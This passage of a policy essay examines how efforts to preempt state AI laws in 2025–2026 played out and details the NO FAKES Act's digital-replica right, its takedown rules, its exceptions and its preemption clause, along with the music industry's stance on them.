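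Blackburn's concern for the industry doesn't prove that the industry persuaded her. She had worked on children's online safety for years and distrusted large technology companies, so she might have opposed the moratorium even if Tennessee had never passed the ELVIS Act. In her statement abandoning the compromise, she asked for federal laws on child safety and privacy. She mentioned creators, but not the ELVIS Act or the NO FAKES Act.

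Many people outside the music industry also opposed the moratorium. Forty attorneys general (37 by Blackburn's count) and 260 state legislators had written to congressional leaders against it. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove it. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to lawmakers. One was Megan Garcia, who is suing an AI company because she believes its chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

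Conservative activists pressured Republicans in particular. In the Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*, Mike Davis described going on Steve Bannon's podcast to urge viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies. He also said he had texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, said Republicans' "animus surrounding Big Tech" had made the difference. The article covers governors, think tanks and children's groups at length but does not mention the music industry's lobbying.

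In The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited a wide range of advocacy groups. His organization was one of those groups, and the RIAA also had reasons to praise the senators it worked with on the NO FAKES Act. But Winters' account fits the events of 30 June better than Glazier's, because it explains why Blackburn changed her mind within a day.

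Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of the deal. According to Brown and O'Brien, he said those who hated the moratorium included China, California's Democratic governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups". He did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed him. The Associated Press did not report that he blamed the music industry, and he maintained that the agreement had "protected the rights of creative artists".

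The industry probably mattered most before the final weekend. It had helped Tennessee pass a law that Blackburn wanted to defend, which gave her a concrete reason to oppose her party's leaders early on. Her opposition forced Cruz to negotiate. The compromise offered musicians much of what they wanted, at least on paper, and she accepted it. If musicians had been the only people objecting on 30 June, she might well have kept to the deal.

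## Later preemption proposals and the terms the RIAA accepts

The RIAA does not oppose all preemption. On 18 June 2026, less than a year after applauding the Senate for removing the moratorium, it praised the NO FAKES Act for creating "one national rule" on voice and likeness. That bill would override some state laws, but it would also create a federal right that record companies could enforce. After July 2025, supporters of preemption tried several other approaches and only gradually began to offer creators something in return.

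### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, Republican leaders in the House considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were again circulating text to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The proposal had the same main drawback for musicians as the moratorium, because they could have lost state protection while the NO FAKES Act was still waiting for a vote. Negotiators left preemption out of the final defense bill.

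President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also used broadband money to put pressure on states, as the 2025 Senate text would have. States with "onerous" AI laws would become ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left after a state has paid for its networks.

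Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety, data-center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The advisers could add other exceptions, but the list did not include performers' voices. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the ELVIS Act remained in force. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, wrote that month that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

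The administration's main target was Colorado's AI Act, which did not concern music. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override acts like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Six months after the order, however, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that other states were increasingly regulating AI.

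### What creators were offered in 2026

In March 2026 Blackburn released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws with a single federal rulebook. The draft also included the NO FAKES Act and measures to protect children.

The White House published its own legislative framework on 20 March. It sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" and recommended that Congress consider protecting people from unauthorized digital replicas, with exceptions for parody, satire and news. The RIAA's June statement, *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), quotes the passage on digital replicas at length but does not comment on the framework's broader plan to override state AI laws.

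In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In return, the draft would have required certain developers to address risks before releasing a model and given the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law, but neither measure would have helped singers.

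The proposal probably posed little threat to musicians either. The two members' bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast notes that it would preserve generally applicable laws and rules for people who use AI, so the ELVIS Act should survive. California's law on disclosing training data, which mattered to songwriters in 2025, is less certain to survive because it imposes a transparency duty on developers, although it isn't clear that this duty concerns risk.

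Meanwhile, Blackburn was negotiating a larger deal. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the White House offered to support bills on child safety and deepfakes if Congress overrode some state AI laws. Blackburn's spokesperson said the package would include the NO FAKES Act, age verification and the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, and would not be "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". That suggests subject-matter preemption, which bars states only from legislating on topics the federal law covers.

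This was close to the protections-first approach Blackburn had asked for in May 2025. It also gave her leverage, since the White House needed her support. It is unclear whether the RIAA would have accepted the whole package. In a statement on 18 June, a week after news of the talks, the RIAA backed the NO FAKES Act but did not mention the package.

### The right in the NO FAKES Act

Blackburn, Coons, Tillis and Klobuchar introduced a revised NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026, with a companion bill in the House. The details below come from the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the substitute text that Coons and Blackburn prepared for the Judiciary Committee.

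The bill would give every person, living or dead, a property right over digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica must be new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as a particular person. It must also show that person in a performance they never gave, or materially change the "fundamental character" of one they did. The definition excludes authorized sampling, remixing and remastering.

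During their lifetime, people could license the right but not sell it outright. A license would need a signed agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and could last at most ten years. A minor's license could last at most five years, and a court would have to approve the agreement. These limits would not apply to licenses under a union contract that covers digital replicas. After a license expired, a company could keep using replicas made under it, as long as the company followed the original terms.

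The right would last ten years after death. Heirs or other owners could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they kept using the person's voice or likeness publicly. A singer's estate could meet that condition simply by keeping old recordings on sale.

The bill would impose liability for making an unauthorized replica available to the public. It would also cover supplying a product or service that is designed mainly to clone specific people without permission, that has little other commercial use, or that its supplier knowingly markets for that purpose. The maker of a general music generator would not normally be liable unless it advertised the product as a way to imitate a particular singer. This probably helps explain why OpenAI could support the bill.

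In the earlier example of the Nashville star, the fan who released a song with a clone of the star's voice and the seller of the cloning app could both be liable if they knew what they were doing. The advertiser who hired a human impersonator would not be liable, because no computer generated the imitation, so the star would still need state law to sue the advertiser.

A label with an exclusive recording contract, or an exclusive license to distribute the singer's recordings, could sue in its own name, as it can under the ELVIS Act. A successful plaintiff would receive a fixed sum or actual damages plus profits, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $5,000 per fake work for individuals and $25,000 for most companies, so a label would not have to prove how much money it lost to a fake song.

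### Takedowns and exceptions

The bill would let singers and labels get fakes removed without suing. A platform that received a valid notice would have to take down the material as soon as technologically and practically feasible. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the material's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file. A platform that followed these rules would avoid liability, but one that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 for each fake work.

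Whoever posted the material could send a counter-notice. The platform could then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sued. Anyone who knowingly made a false claim in either kind of notice would owe at least $25,000.

The bill would also help plaintiffs get around section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 makes an exception for intellectual property law, and the bill would place the new right within that exception. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether it also covers state publicity laws, so a record company suing a platform under Tennessee's ELVIS Act could lose on that issue alone. The federal right would therefore help record companies even in Tennessee.

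The bill exempts replicas used in genuine news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as brief or negligible uses. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas. Separate exclusions protect nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions.

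### Which state laws the bill would override

The preemption clause would override state claims over digital replicas in an "expressive work", a term the bill does not define but which plainly includes songs. States could probably still pass laws on replicas in ordinary advertising.

The clause then preserves any state-law right to sue over a digital replica if that right existed on 2 January 2025. A parallel exception covers older state laws on cloning tools. The ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024, and the law firm Holland & Knight advised that it would survive (Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The 2024 Illinois law on AI replicas should also survive. States could also keep passing laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas.

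The sponsors' summary, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), describes this as preempting "future state laws". That slightly understates the clause's reach, because the cutoff date was more than a year before the sponsors introduced the bill, and the clause would also override laws that states passed in between. It could limit Tennessee too. If the state added a new right to sue to the ELVIS Act in 2027, that right might not survive because it did not exist on the cutoff date.

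### "One national rule"

In its 20 May 2026 statement, the RIAA (2026) said that the bill would reduce litigation by letting platforms avoid liability if they promptly removed fakes. On 18 June it repeated the point but added that the bill would create "one national rule". A year earlier, Glazier had said that federal and state governments both had a critical role.

Calling the bill "one national rule" is also inaccurate, because a platform would have to follow the federal law as well as Tennessee's, Illinois's and any other state law that met the cutoff. The bill would block new state laws of this kind but leave most existing ones in place. A singer in Nashville could rely on both the federal right and the state one.

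There is a good case that the RIAA has been consistent. In 2025 the Human Artistry Campaign objected to the lack of any federal replacement for state laws, not to national standards themselves. The NO FAKES Act creates a federal right before overriding state law, overrides it only on the same subject, and keeps the older state laws. Even two of the moratorium's most determined opponents in music, the American Federation of Musicians and Songwriters of North America, endorsed the 2026 bill.

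The less flattering reading is that the RIAA defended state lawmaking only while it was useful. It had helped shape the ELVIS Act, and the NO FAKES Act would preserve that law while limiting what other states could do. Federal law might then stop a state from giving singers stronger remedies or letting them decide whether their label could sue. The RIAA also had a practical reason to accept limits on the states, because the bill needs technology companies' support. The Independent Film & Television Alliance welcomed the "key preemption clause" when it endorsed the bill.

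The two readings are compatible, because the RIAA's principle and its members' interests have so far supported the same positions. A harder test would be an offer to pass the NO FAKES Act in return for overriding state laws that matter more to songwriters than to record companies, such as those on training data. The bill does not address training. David Israelite, who heads the National Music Publishers' Association, endorsed it but said that creators still needed protection against unlicensed training. The RIAA did not say in its May and June 2026 statements whether it would accept such a trade, but it did make clear that it will give up some future state laws on voices in exchange for a federal right its members can enforce.

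### Free-speech objections

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, but several members had doubts. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and that Democrat Alex Padilla noted the duties the bill would place on platforms. Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) reports that free-speech groups also objected to the June package that contained the bill. The RIAA, however, counts "free speech advocates" among the bill's supporters.

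Cruz asked on the Senate floor on 30 September whether the bill might make people liable for satire from sites like The Onion, or for AI-generated images of the kind Trump shares on social media (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)). Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", and pointed to the hearings and committee work behind it. The sponsors had added the counter-notice procedure in May to protect speech.

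The exemption for satire answers part of Cruz's objection, since The Onion would have a strong defense in court. But a platform would first have to decide whether to remove the video. It could owe a great deal of money for ignoring a valid notice, but would usually lose nothing by removing a lawful joke. To contest the removal, the person who posted the joke would have to provide a notarized signature and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court. Even then, the video could stay offline for two weeks, and a joke about the news may be out of date by the time it returns.

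The bill contains some protection against this. People who send notices must consider the exceptions in good faith, and a platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a video is not a digital replica would owe only actual damages. But a realistic parody is a digital replica, so the platform would have to judge whether it was lawful satire. That is a harder question, and the limit on damages would not protect a platform that got it wrong.

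### The position in December 2026

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 24 June, where it joined the calendar of bills awaiting a vote. On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. He told Blackburn he was "happy to work with" her. The Senate could still pass the bill, but only with Cruz's agreement or by giving it scarce floor time. The House would also have to pass it.

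The larger package had already stalled. Raw Story, drawing on a Politico report, said that Cruz had failed to help broker an agreement on it. Over the summer he had told Trump in the Oval Office that it had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. The House had meanwhile passed its own bipartisan child-safety package by mid-July (Miller, 2026, in *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*), so the two chambers lacked a common starting point on that part of the deal.

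If Congress does not pass the NO FAKES Act before its session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will have to be reintroduced, and three of the four senators who led it are leaving the Senate. Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee in November and must resign from the Senate to take office in January, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026). Klobuchar won the governorship of Minnesota, and Tillis did not seek reelection.

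Either Blackburn or the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, who signed the ELVIS Act, will choose her replacement, depending on when she resigns. The appointee will hold the seat until the November 2028 election (Skinner (2026), in *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*). Tennessee's music industry can expect a sympathetic senator, but not one with Blackburn's years of work on the bill or her experience bargaining with Cruz and the White House.

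Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a broad override of state AI laws less likely. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" for the FRONTIER Act, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The NO FAKES Act, by contrast, would block most new state laws on replicas in songs and films, even those that protected performers better than the federal right. If House Democrats apply Trahan's approach to the NO FAKES Act, the RIAA may have to choose between the single rule it praised in June and the votes the bill needs to pass.
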